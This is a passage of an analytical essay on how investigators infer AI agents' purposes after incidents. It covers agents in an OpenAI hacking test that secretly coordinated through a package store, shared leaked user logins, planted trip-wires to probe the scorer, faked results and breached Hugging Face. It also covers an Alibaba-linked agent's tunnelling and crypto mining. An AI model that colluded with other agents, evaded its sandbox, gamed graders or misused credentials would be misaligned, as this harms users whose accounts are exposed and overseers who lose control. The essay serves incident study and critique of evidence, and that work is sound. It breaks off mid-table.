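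Training may explain why agents were so quick to communicate in this way. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this taught them that contact with other agents is useful. In one training run, the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The model behind most of the July activity was in training while the first board existed, so it may have kept the habit after OpenAI erased the messages.

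Resampling, which Anthropic used on the Mythos 5 transcript, could test this by restarting the agent from a point before it thought of sending messages. But OpenAI had sensibly locked away the model's weights, so Wijk and colleagues could not query the model. That ruled out the most direct test of why the agents acted as they did.

### Material that agents left for one another

Once the July board existed, agents did prepare things for other agents to use later. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 wanted to read a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar test, so it asked on the board for login details. The next day another agent took up the request. According to OpenAI, it found 14 logins that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and posted them on the board.

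Posting the logins was deliberate setup, since the agent could have used them without telling anyone. It gave other agents access to users' accounts. The agent did not find a way into Hugging Face's own servers until the following morning, so it probably did not have the takeover of those servers in mind when it posted the logins.

Agents also assigned one another work. A second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget arrived on the morning of 9 July, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings so it could continue the research. This successor issued hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

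An agent may carry out a step only to be helpful, while the agent that assigned the step has a plan. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One paused because it recognised that it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If investigators had only the actions of the agent that carried out a step, they might attribute the assigning agent's plan to it.

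The clearest setup was a device the agents called a trip-wire. Agents wanted to know how the test's scorer worked, but the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. One agent realised it could leave behind a small program that would detect when the scorer ran and post a message to the board. Wijk and colleagues counted 351 trip-wire messages, including some false alarms that agents set off themselves.

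The later use of a trip-wire is good evidence of its purpose. A trip-wire could not help the agent that left it, because that agent would have stopped before any report arrived. It could also interfere with the scoring and make the agent lose its own result. An agent therefore has hardly any reason to build one except to inform others after its run ends, and several agents wrote this in their reasoning. One noted that the trip-wire helped its peers and that the agent itself would never see the results.

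The agent that invented the trip-wire decided not to use its own and deleted the program minutes before submitting. It estimated that the trip-wire had more than a 10% chance of spoiling the agent's result and would add little to what was already on the board. Other agents took larger risks under pressure. Agents acting as recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin the tasks those agents were working on.

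Some preparations had no known effect. In the days before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent in one run planted a substitute for a trusted software image in the package store so that the target in its own test would load it. OpenAI found no sign that anything loaded it. Planting it was still setup, as Mythos 5's registrations would have been if its run had crashed. An investigator who worked backwards from the Hugging Face breach would have no reason to look at it.

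The same backward search would also turn up an event on 26 May, about six weeks before the attack, when agents used six leaked Hugging Face logins to create a repository on the site and run a small program there. This resembles a rehearsal, but it happened during unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July breach. The agents were looking for files, and Hugging Face hosts many.

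### "Laying the groundwork"

OpenAI's wording sometimes suggests a purpose that the record only partly supports. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that on 11 July an agent built a tool for sending further instructions to a compromised Hugging Face server, "laying the groundwork to potentially scale" the attack. Agents were running commands on several Hugging Face servers within two hours of running their first command on one.

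The tool checked for new instructions every five seconds, which would be pointless for a single command, so the agent clearly built it for continued use. It is less clear whether the agent built it to reach more servers. The tool kept separate results for each server, which suggests that the agent expected several. But Hugging Face spreads this kind of work over many machines, and an agent trying to reach only one of them would still need to know which had replied.

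The test of intention set out earlier is whether the agent would have built the tool even with only one server to control. It probably would have, since it needed some way to send commands and collect the results. OpenAI quotes no reasoning from the agent at that point that would settle this. In OpenAI's blog post, a leading agent asks the others to hold off while it prepares to copy out data, which suggests a more immediate aim. "Laying the groundwork" accurately describes what the tool made possible, and "potentially" is a fair hedge, but the phrase is not good evidence that the agent intended to spread.

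The blog post contains a more misleading example. On 9 July an agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. According to OpenAI, the agent hoped that an earlier agent's run there had solved its task. It found nothing helpful but "established a stronghold" from which to launch future attacks. By this account, the agent went there to find a solution and still had access to the application when the search failed. Agents later used that access opportunistically against Hugging Face, but "stronghold" makes it sound as if the first agent had planned for this.

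### What the agents of 19 July found

On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator logins for OpenAI's package store. Six days later, agents in a separate test run, using a different model, found the encrypted key in a part of the store that anyone could read, together with the means to decrypt it and the code for using it. They then made themselves administrators too.

The later agents reused this material opportunistically. OpenAI describes it as "left by" earlier activity, which leaves open whether the earlier agents meant anyone to find it. They may have been sharing it with agents running at the same time, using the store as their own workspace, or just not cleaning up. Sharing is much more plausible here than it was for the token in the backup run, because agents shared more than 5,000 files through the main board in the week to 13 July.

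Even if the earlier agents shared the key with fellow agents in July, that would not show that they meant to equip a different model in a later run. The trip-wires show that agents sometimes prepared for a time after their own runs had ended, but those agents wanted to help others get past the scorer. OpenAI quotes no reasoning from whichever agent stored the key, so the agent's purpose remains unknown.

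The later agents also needed little in common with the earlier ones. Their model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, but OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour. The later agents needed only access to the same store and a task that made administrator rights useful, without any agreement with the earlier agents.

### Solutions or the scorer

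OpenAI and the outside investigators gave different accounts of the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says in the technical report that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, similarly write that around 700 agents took part to get the answers from Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents were more interested in the scorer. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many were sure their own task was impossible, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked in order to fool it. They hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

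An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
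| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have given both of the first two reasons. When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives are hard to separate because an agent might want another agent's records for either reason.

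The two accounts are closer than they first appear. OpenAI also reports that, because of what they believed about the grader, many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. Part of the confusion comes from the word "solution", which can mean either the flag or a genuine exploit for the weakness. Most of the agents already had the flag but not the exploit.

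The agents' actions also support the scorer account. PHASEONE10841's successor hoped that Hugging Face might be running the software that agents had to attack in the test, and it assigned agents to look for a connection. When they found none, the successor appears to have lost interest. An agent that wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake would have had no reason to stop there.

There is stronger evidence that the agents went to the board because they were stuck. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Calculating this figure does not require interpreting the agents' reasoning.

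The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted the flag they computed on 8 July and received full marks. An investigator who knew only how the scorer really worked would see no point in the attack and might suspect a hidden motive. The attack makes sense once the investigator knows what the agents believed at the time.

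### What each review could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but for the analysis they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought. To check for gaps, they took 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely author, so their records cover most of what happened on the board.

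Wijk and colleagues' first set of transcripts was much less complete. It grew to about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, and contained only about 30% of the agents' activity on the board. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board at all, some of which were already in the first set. From the larger collection, the researchers learned that agents had successfully faked the results of some of their own recorded actions. They still saw only agents that had used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so they can't say how often agents left notes that nobody answered.

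OpenAI also set the dates of the review, which started from 26 June because, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the store that day. Nearly all the material that Wijk and colleagues examined dates from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the May notes, the models' training or the events of 19 July. OpenAI's finding that agents often wrote notes as memory aids therefore has no independent check.

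Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, although all the fakes they found were small tests. Wijk and colleagues disclose in their notes that OpenAI could remove unpublished information and that it limited the verbatim chain of thought to thirty extracts. They add that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

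OpenAI could see more, including the training records, but it was investigating itself. It reviewed millions of runs with AI monitors that it had improved using what it learned from the incident. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it does not say how often they flag harmless runs, a mistake Mohammadi's smaller judge made.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. The blog post quotes some of the models. In July, before either was published, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has left the company, called for a detailed transcript showing how the agent had justified its behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).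 The missing employee reasoning matters most for judging the people who let the tests continue.

### The shared logins and the advice of 27 June

OpenAI gave many of its agents the same login for the package store so that they could install software. The login worked for that, and nothing suggests that anyone chose it to let the agents communicate. After the outage in early July, OpenAI stopped giving it to new runs, but agents built the second board without it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough to build it. A separate login for each agent would therefore not have prevented the July board, although the shared one did help agents become administrators in June.

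Before May, a careful engineer could have foreseen that a store open to many isolated agents would let them pass notes, but it was harder to foresee that agents with unrelated tasks would do so. That became easier to foresee in late May, when, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Under negligence law, such knowledge would raise the standard expected of the people who kept the arrangement in place.

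On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, a decision that drew more attention than any other.

They did not know that agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. They also seem not to have known that agents had become administrators of the store the day before, because OpenAI reports discovering this only on 5 July. Scanning a network is less surprising in a hacking test than elsewhere. But they knew that agents that were supposed to be isolated were in contact and moving beyond their own sandboxes. That was a failure of the main safeguard, whatever happened afterwards.

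On those facts, letting the run continue looks like a poor decision even without the breach. But OpenAI does not say why the staff thought stopping was unnecessary or how disruptive it would have been, and both would help settle the question. Stopping may have been more disruptive than it sounds, since OpenAI says it is only now building tools to halt tests quickly across the company.

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The staff of 27 June would probably have broken this rule, because they had established that the alert was real. But OpenAI wrote the rule after the incident, so judging them by it would repeat the mistake Denning warned against in *Roe*.

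Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, blocked the weakness it had found, and erased the messages. When testing resumed on 7 July, agents took about a day to start another board and reach the internet by a new route. An earlier stop would have made a difference only if it had led someone to ask why agents were communicating. The restart on 7 July was closer to the attack than the advice of 27 June, and the people who approved the restart knew that agents had taken over the store.

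The leaders who handled the outage may not have known about the board. OpenAI says its existence and significance were not apparent to them, even though an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had described it in June. So the information did not reach the people who needed it. That criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because it rests on what different people at OpenAI knew at the time.

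OpenAI's technical report says that with hindsight some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have". Only the second wording admits a mistake. Neither account claims that an earlier response would have stopped the attack, but *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that claim to OpenAI in its headline. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) has a more careful headline, but it still calls the signals warnings of a breach that nobody had yet imagined.

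Better evidence about OpenAI's management comes from before the attack. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives about security months earlier, and executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Hindsight can't have shaped emails written before the breach, but it can still affect which ones a newspaper reports, since staff at a large company probably send many warnings about things that never happen. The emails also concern OpenAI's security in general, so they are stronger evidence about the executives than about the on-call staff of 27 June.

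## ROME, an agent whose purpose was inferred from thin records

ROME is a language model that a research team linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trained to write software and carry out other long tasks with tools. Anthropic and OpenAI could read their agents' transcripts, but outsiders who want to know what ROME was doing have only two paragraphs in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper mostly about how the team built and trained the model.

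### What the team reported

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several runs. It compared the alert times with its reinforcement learning records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent itself had started the commands that led to the traffic.

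The team reports that the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer. Firewalls usually stop outsiders from connecting in, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine connects outward, and whoever controls the other end can send commands back. The agent also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The team writes that no task prompt asked for either action and that the tasks did not require them.

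A match between the times of the alerts and the agent's tool use is good evidence only if the agent was not running tools nearly all the time. If it was running them 95% of the time, ten unrelated alerts would have about a 60% chance of all falling during tool use. The team refers to specific episodes of tool use, which is better, but does not say how many there were. The logs are stronger evidence, and they make it fairly clear that the agent's commands produced the traffic.

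The records don't make it clear why the agent ran those commands. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but the two terms conflict, because something instrumental is a means to an end and a side effect is something that happens on the way to one. The agent intended the mining if it wanted coins to buy something it needed, but not if the mining came about through something else it was doing. The team doesn't say what end the mining served.

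### What the team did not publish

The team examined the model's logs and ran a statistical analysis of unsafe behaviour across its whole dataset, but published neither. Readers can't see the agent's reasoning, commands or tasks, or the order of its actions. They also don't know how many episodes did and did not involve mining, whether the mining earned anything, or who controlled the far end of the tunnel.

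The missing order of events matters most for the tunnel. The team describes the tunnel and the mining in consecutive sentences, so a reader can easily assume the tunnel was preparation for the mining. The paper doesn't show that the two happened in the same episode, or which came first. Developers also open such tunnels for ordinary reasons, such as showing a colleague a program running on their own machine. The team built some of its tasks from terminal sessions collected on developer forums, and the agent may have picked up the technique there.

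The agent could have started the mining without choosing to. Criminals hide mining programs in software packages, and the team drew its tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If the agent installed an infected package, it would have started the code that led to the mining traffic, and that would fit the team's description of the logs. The team may well have ruled this out, but it does not report doing so.

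The agent may not even have been ROME. The two paragraphs refer only to "the agent". They mention reinforcement learning, which points to ROME, but they appear in a section on collecting training data and begin with generating example runs, which the team did with several models, including Claude.

Soon after the story reached the press in March 2026, an X account called FutureLab posted another explanation, which circulated as Alibaba's reply. According to the post, the model was assigned a security audit of a server with unusually high processor use, and it decided to simulate a mining program to create a suspicious process. If so, the mining was a misguided attempt at the task, not an attempt to make money. But the post describes an isolated sandbox with no effect on anything outside it, which is hard to reconcile with a tunnel to an external address. It also describes one episode that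 monitoring caught immediately, while the paper describes repeated alerts that the team at first misunderstood. The task prompt from that one episode would show whether the post was right about it.

### What the press added

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that "went rogue" and took up a "side hustle". Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* also describes an escape. The agent did get past the intended limits of its sandbox, but in the team's set-up the sandbox holds only the agent's tools and files, and a proxy passes the agent's requests to a model running elsewhere. The tunnel gave somebody outside a possible way in, and nothing in the paper suggests that the model left the system it was running on.

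"Secretly" is also unsupported, because the team reports no attempt by the agent to hide the mining. The team did encourage that reading by writing that the mining was "quietly diverting compute away from training". Live Science also says the behaviour did not appear during training, although the alerts came from the training servers. That mistake may come from the team's remark that its first warning came from the firewall, not from its training curves.

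The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* stays closer to the paper and explains how the team matched the times. But "hijacked" and "commandeered" suggest that the agent seized processors, when it may have misused ones that the training system had already made available to it.

Other outlets supplied a motive. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the incident to warnings about "convergent instrumental goals", the idea that agents with very different aims will find things like money and computing power useful. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* states as fact that ROME's optimisation process had identified extra computing and financial resources as useful for its objectives. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Goes Rogue,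 Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* offers a "translation" of the team's label, in which the AI took processors for mining because it had worked out that more computing power would improve its performance.

That last motive conflicts with the facts, since mining uses up computing power and the team complains that it took power away from training. Money might have been useful to the agent, but the paper mentions no purchase or attempted purchase. Claude Mythos 5 did look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and investigators know why because it wrote down its reason.

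Axios asked the team and Alibaba for comment but got no immediate reply. The OECD's public database of AI incidents then listed the story as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), with an AI-generated summary that calls the tunnels covert. The entry's explanation for listing the case starts with a wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot, which Axios had mentioned as background to the ROME story. A researcher counting the database's entries would include ROME without learning anything about why the agent acted.

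### Mental terms and untested alternatives

Summerfield and colleagues criticised this kind of reading the year before, in a paper comparing research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language. They argue that scheming research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in mental terms that the results don't support.

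Their example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. The public account of ROME also lacks the prompts and transcript.

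The ape research also shows what an untested alternative explanation can look like. The chimpanzee Nim once produced a sixteen-sign "sentence" made up entirely of repeated requests for an orange. Herb Terrace asked whether the chimpanzees were composing sentences or just signing more or less at random until a treat arrived. A similar question applies to ROME, since an agent that tries many commands during reinforcement learning can retain a useless one that happened to accompany success. The team does not report whether the episodes with mining scored well.

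Summerfield and colleagues hold that an agent deceives someone only if it gives false information while keeping an accurate picture of the facts itself. By analogy, ROME mined "secretly" only if it in some way registered that the team would object and acted to avoid detection. The alerts and their timing give no evidence about whether it did.

Their criticism has limits, because they were writing in 2025, largely about invented scenarios, such as blackmail stories, that pushed models towards bad behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later were not in such a scenario. They also compare a single anecdote to a tennis player wrongly calling a serve out, because only repetition can show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. ROME's violations recurred over several runs, which makes a one-off accident unlikely. But an infected package or a trained habit would also cause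 repeated violations, so the repetition does little to distinguish those explanations from a search for resources.

### Believing and acting

Summerfield and colleagues also reject the precautionary argument that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should perhaps accept almost any data as evidence of it so they can take control measures in time. They say that choosing the right response requires an unbiased assessment, that letting the stakes change how people read the evidence encourages groupthink, and that unreliable work damages the whole field's credibility.

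They are right that how bad it would be if ROME were seeking resources has no bearing on whether it was. But it does affect what the team should do, which their reply does not address. By Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is justified when the probability of the loss exceeds the burden of the precaution divided by the size of the loss, so even a very low probability can justify acting when the loss is large.

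Suppose the team thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent is seeking resources and will cause a $1 million loss by doing so again. The expected loss is $20,000. Blocking outside connections for $5,000 is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, while abandoning a model that cost $500,000 to train is worthwhile only above 50%. The team's 2% belief therefore justifies blocking connections but not abandoning the model.

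The precautionary argument therefore justifies easy safeguards on weak evidence, but not announcing that an agent freed itself. Blocking outside connections would also have stopped an infected package or an attacker's tunnel, so the team did not need to know the agent's purpose before doing it. According to Axios, the team tightened the restrictions on the model. It also created training tasks with planted hazards, such as malicious files, and example runs that avoided them.

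Anyone who argues for precaution has to consider the harm done by false alarms. If researchers raise the alarm over every odd log entry, they will lose credibility and engineers will start to ignore them. The agent's purpose matters much more for drastic measures, such as withdrawing a model, because a model that seeks resources may do so in many other settings, while an infected package can simply be removed.

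### Scoring incidents from public posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to turn caution about evidence into a procedure. Besides scheming itself, they count behaviour as "scheming-related" if it resembles scheming or could lead to it, even if it is only covert or only misaligned. Claude Opus 4.6 scored, from 0 to 9, each of the 183,420 X posts left after a first automated screening. The posts dated from October 2025 to March 2026.

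A post scores 2 if it makes a claim without a transcript, screenshot or link, and 3 if it has some evidence but an ordinary mistake or a misunderstanding is at least as plausible. The lowest score that counts as an incident is 5, which requires a transcript or screenshot that makes the innocent explanations less plausible. Under the instructions, the model should choose the lower of two scores when it is unsure, and default to mundane error when it can't tell an error from scheming.

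Of the 698 incidents in the final count, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. None scored 9. As a check, two experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. Claude therefore read the posts much as the experts did, but they all saw the same screenshots, so their agreement can't show that they were right about why an agent acted.

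The ROME account would probably score only 2 or 3 on this scale, because it comes without a transcript and the innocent explanations remain plausible. The method also leaves out experiments and sandboxed systems. A score that low seems too harsh on the question of whether the mining happened, since a named team that has checked its logs deserves more trust than an anonymous post, but it seems about right on the question of the agent's purpose.

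In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, the standing instructions it ran under, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. This additional record made a malicious owner a less likely explanation, but it left open what in the model or its situation produced the post.

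Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that telling scheming from malfunction is perhaps their most fundamental problem. Google's Antigravity coding tool, asked to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's drive, but a badly aimed command explains that. Another agent, asked to create a realistic demonstration account, used stored credentials to write a paid subscription into the live database. That looks more purposeful, and it resembles the sales-report run's use of the token, but it could still be an overeager attempt to do the job. The more severe incidents were generally hard to attribute to scheming, because poor understanding of instructions could explain them.

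The method also can't show how often agents behave this way. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. A growing tendency to scheme could explain the difference, but so could more people using agents, more capable agents, or better screenshots. Assuming mundane error by default keeps false alarms down but misses subtle cases. The most successful covert behaviour would never appear in the collection, because no user would notice it.

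### The records that would have settled it

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the records that would distinguish between possible causes of an incident. Here is their list applied to ROME.

| Record | What it would show about ROME |
|---|---|
| Task prompt and system prompt | Whether the task was a security audit, as the post on X claimed |
| Files, packages and web pages the agent took in | Whether an infected package or a planted instruction led to the mining |
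| Reasoning and commands, in order | Whether the agent chose to mine, and whether it opened the tunnel for that purpose |
| The tunnel's address and login details | Who controlled the other end |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model acted, and whether it would do so again in a rerun |
| Training method and feedback | Whether training could have encouraged the behaviour |

The ordered log of a single mining episode, with its prompt, would have helped most. It could have shown within minutes whether the agent was simulating a miner, installing an infected package or trying to earn money. A score for the episode would also have helped, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists scores among the things logs can contain. The agent's reasoning might still have been misleading, as Claude Mythos 5's partly was, but readers could have checked it against the commands.

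One log would not show how common the behaviour was. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and longer if an investigation becomes necessary. With complete logs, the team could have counted the episodes in which agents opened tunnels but never mined. If there were many, the tunnel would be poor evidence that the agent was preparing to mine.

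When agents work for customers, the main drawback of keeping logs is the risk to privacy. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies, and it agreed with some customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive material in public reports and giving investigators fuller access on request. Privacy is a weaker reason for withholding ROME's logs, because the tasks came mostly from public code and the team's own simulations. Security and commercial secrecy are better reasons, but the team could have removed the address and the login details, or let outsiders read the logs on its premises, as OpenAI did.

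The team read the logs and matched their times to the firewall's, so it probably had most of the records the table lists. Ezell and colleagues found the same problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. From the public advisories, they could not tell whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. They note that developers have poor incentives to share such findings. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems and of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. ROME is a fairly small model, with about 30 billion parameters according to Crypto News Australia, and its mining happened during training, so the team could probably decide for itself whether to publish.

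## The intention quotient, a test of purpose after the event

A complete log of one mining episode in the ROME case would have shown what the agent did and in what order, but an investigator would still have had to infer its purpose. *Towards Responsible AI*, Filip Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, turns that inference into a calculation for use after an AI system has caused harm. Cano Córdoba argues that the makers of an agent that harms people intentionally should face a higher standard than the makers of one that does so negligently or by accident. In some older AI systems, programmers wrote the agent's intentions into its code, where an investigator could read them. When an agent has learned its behaviour, the investigator has to infer its intentions from what it does.

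### The worst, the best and the actual policy

The calculation models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so each state's description must include everything from the past that still matters. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state.

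The investigator picks an outcome, such as a collision, and a moment to examine. A program then computes three probabilities that the outcome will eventually follow from that moment. *Pmax* is the probability under the policy that makes the outcome most likely, *Pmin* the probability under the policy that makes it least likely, and *Pagent* the probability under the agent's own policy. Cano Córdoba calls the gap between the extremes the agency, or scope of agency:

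*agency = Pmax − Pmin*

With an agency of 1, the agent can settle whether the outcome happens. With an agency of 0, nothing it does makes any difference. The intention quotient is the agent's position within the gap:

*intention quotient = (Pagent − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)*

If a driver could make a collision anywhere from 10% to 60% likely, and its policy makes one 50% likely, the agency is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the quotient is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.8. An agent that pursued the outcome with perfect knowledge and skill would score 1. Cano Córdoba accepts somewhat lower scores as evidence of intention, because the agent's training may have ended early, it may be balancing several goals, or the investigator's model of the world may be slightly wrong.

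For a trace (a sequence of states), the investigator averages the agency across the states. They also average the intention quotients, weighting each by the agency in that state, so states where the agent had more influence count for more. If the quotient is 1 where the agency is 0.8, and 0 where the agency is 0.1, the weighted average is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

The three probabilities are all calculated forward from the moment under examination, so later luck doesn't affect them. Two drivers with the same policy in the same state get the same score, even if one hits the pedestrian and the other just misses. That removes one source of outcome bias, though the investigator still knows which outcome to ask about.

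### A car, a puddle and a parked truck

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the car's view and part of the road was slippery. The model had about 120,000 states. Because a car that never moves would never hit anyone, they compared the driver only with policies that keep the car moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

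A verdict required an average agency of at least 0.5. When that was met, a quotient of 0.75 or more counted as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The thesis calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. It recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand, and notes that a criminal court would want stricter ones than a civil court.

The intention quotient was 0.73 on the original trace, but agency was only 0.18. The driver behaved much like one that wanted a collision, but it could have done little to change the result, so there was no verdict.

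In that situation, the investigator generates counterfactual traces, which keep the movements of the car and the pedestrian but change surroundings such as how slippery the road is and where, whether the truck is there, and how careful the pedestrian tends to be. Each altered trace must still be possible in the model and end in the collision. The investigator can then assess the driver's policy on, for example, a dry road with a clear view. A human expert can choose the changes, or a program can draw them from set ranges. The investigator adds traces until a verdict can be reached from the scores or the number of traces reaches a limit.

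With 21 traces, the quotient reached 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, enough to find intention. The researchers then compared this driver with two others in the same scenario.

| How the researchers had built the driver | Traces needed | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
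| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The method recovered purposes the researchers had given the drivers, in a small world they fully understood. Cano Córdoba says a proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgments of the same drivers. But people are an unreliable standard here, since they tend to call a side effect intentional because it is bad.

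The traces also come only from journeys that ended in a collision, so an investigator who follows the method never looks at how the driver behaved near pedestrians it did not hit. Adding traces until a threshold is crossed gives a borderline driver repeated chances to cross it. That probably mattered little in this experiment, where repeated runs gave nearly the same scores.

### Saving a key

The driver that ignored the pedestrian scored in the middle, and the thesis treats middle scores as a sign of negligence or recklessness. But an agent that does not care about an outcome can also get the maximum score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs a key for a recurring job. If it saves the key in notes that other runs share, the job succeeds 90% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that some later run uses the key for something else. If it asks a person for the key each time,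 the job succeeds 60% of the time, because people are slow to answer, but no later run gets the key.

For later access, *Pmax* is 50% and *Pmin* is 0, and saving the key gives 50%. The quotient is 1 and the agency is 0.5, which is evidence of intention under the thresholds of the car experiment. Yet the job alone explains the choice. The quotient for doing the job is also 1, but its agency is only 0.3, which is too low for a conclusion under the same thresholds. An investigator using these thresholds would report that the agent meant to give later runs access, and leave open whether it meant to do its job.

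If the agent also has a private memory that other runs can seldom read, saving the key there gives the same 90% success with only a 10% chance of later access. The best and worst options for later access have not changed, so saving to the shared notes still scores 1. But the job no longer explains why the agent preferred the shared notes. It may use them out of habit, not know about the private memory, want to help other runs with the same job, or want later access. One such choice is weak evidence that it wanted later access, because an indifferent agent would pick the shared notes about half the time. Even if an agent that wanted later access always picked them, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2.

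The investigator can use the formulas to detect the difference by comparing the agent only with options that do the job equally well. The thesis allows this kind of restriction, and the car experiment used one.

| Option | Job succeeds | Later access | Quotient, all options | Quotient, only options that succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
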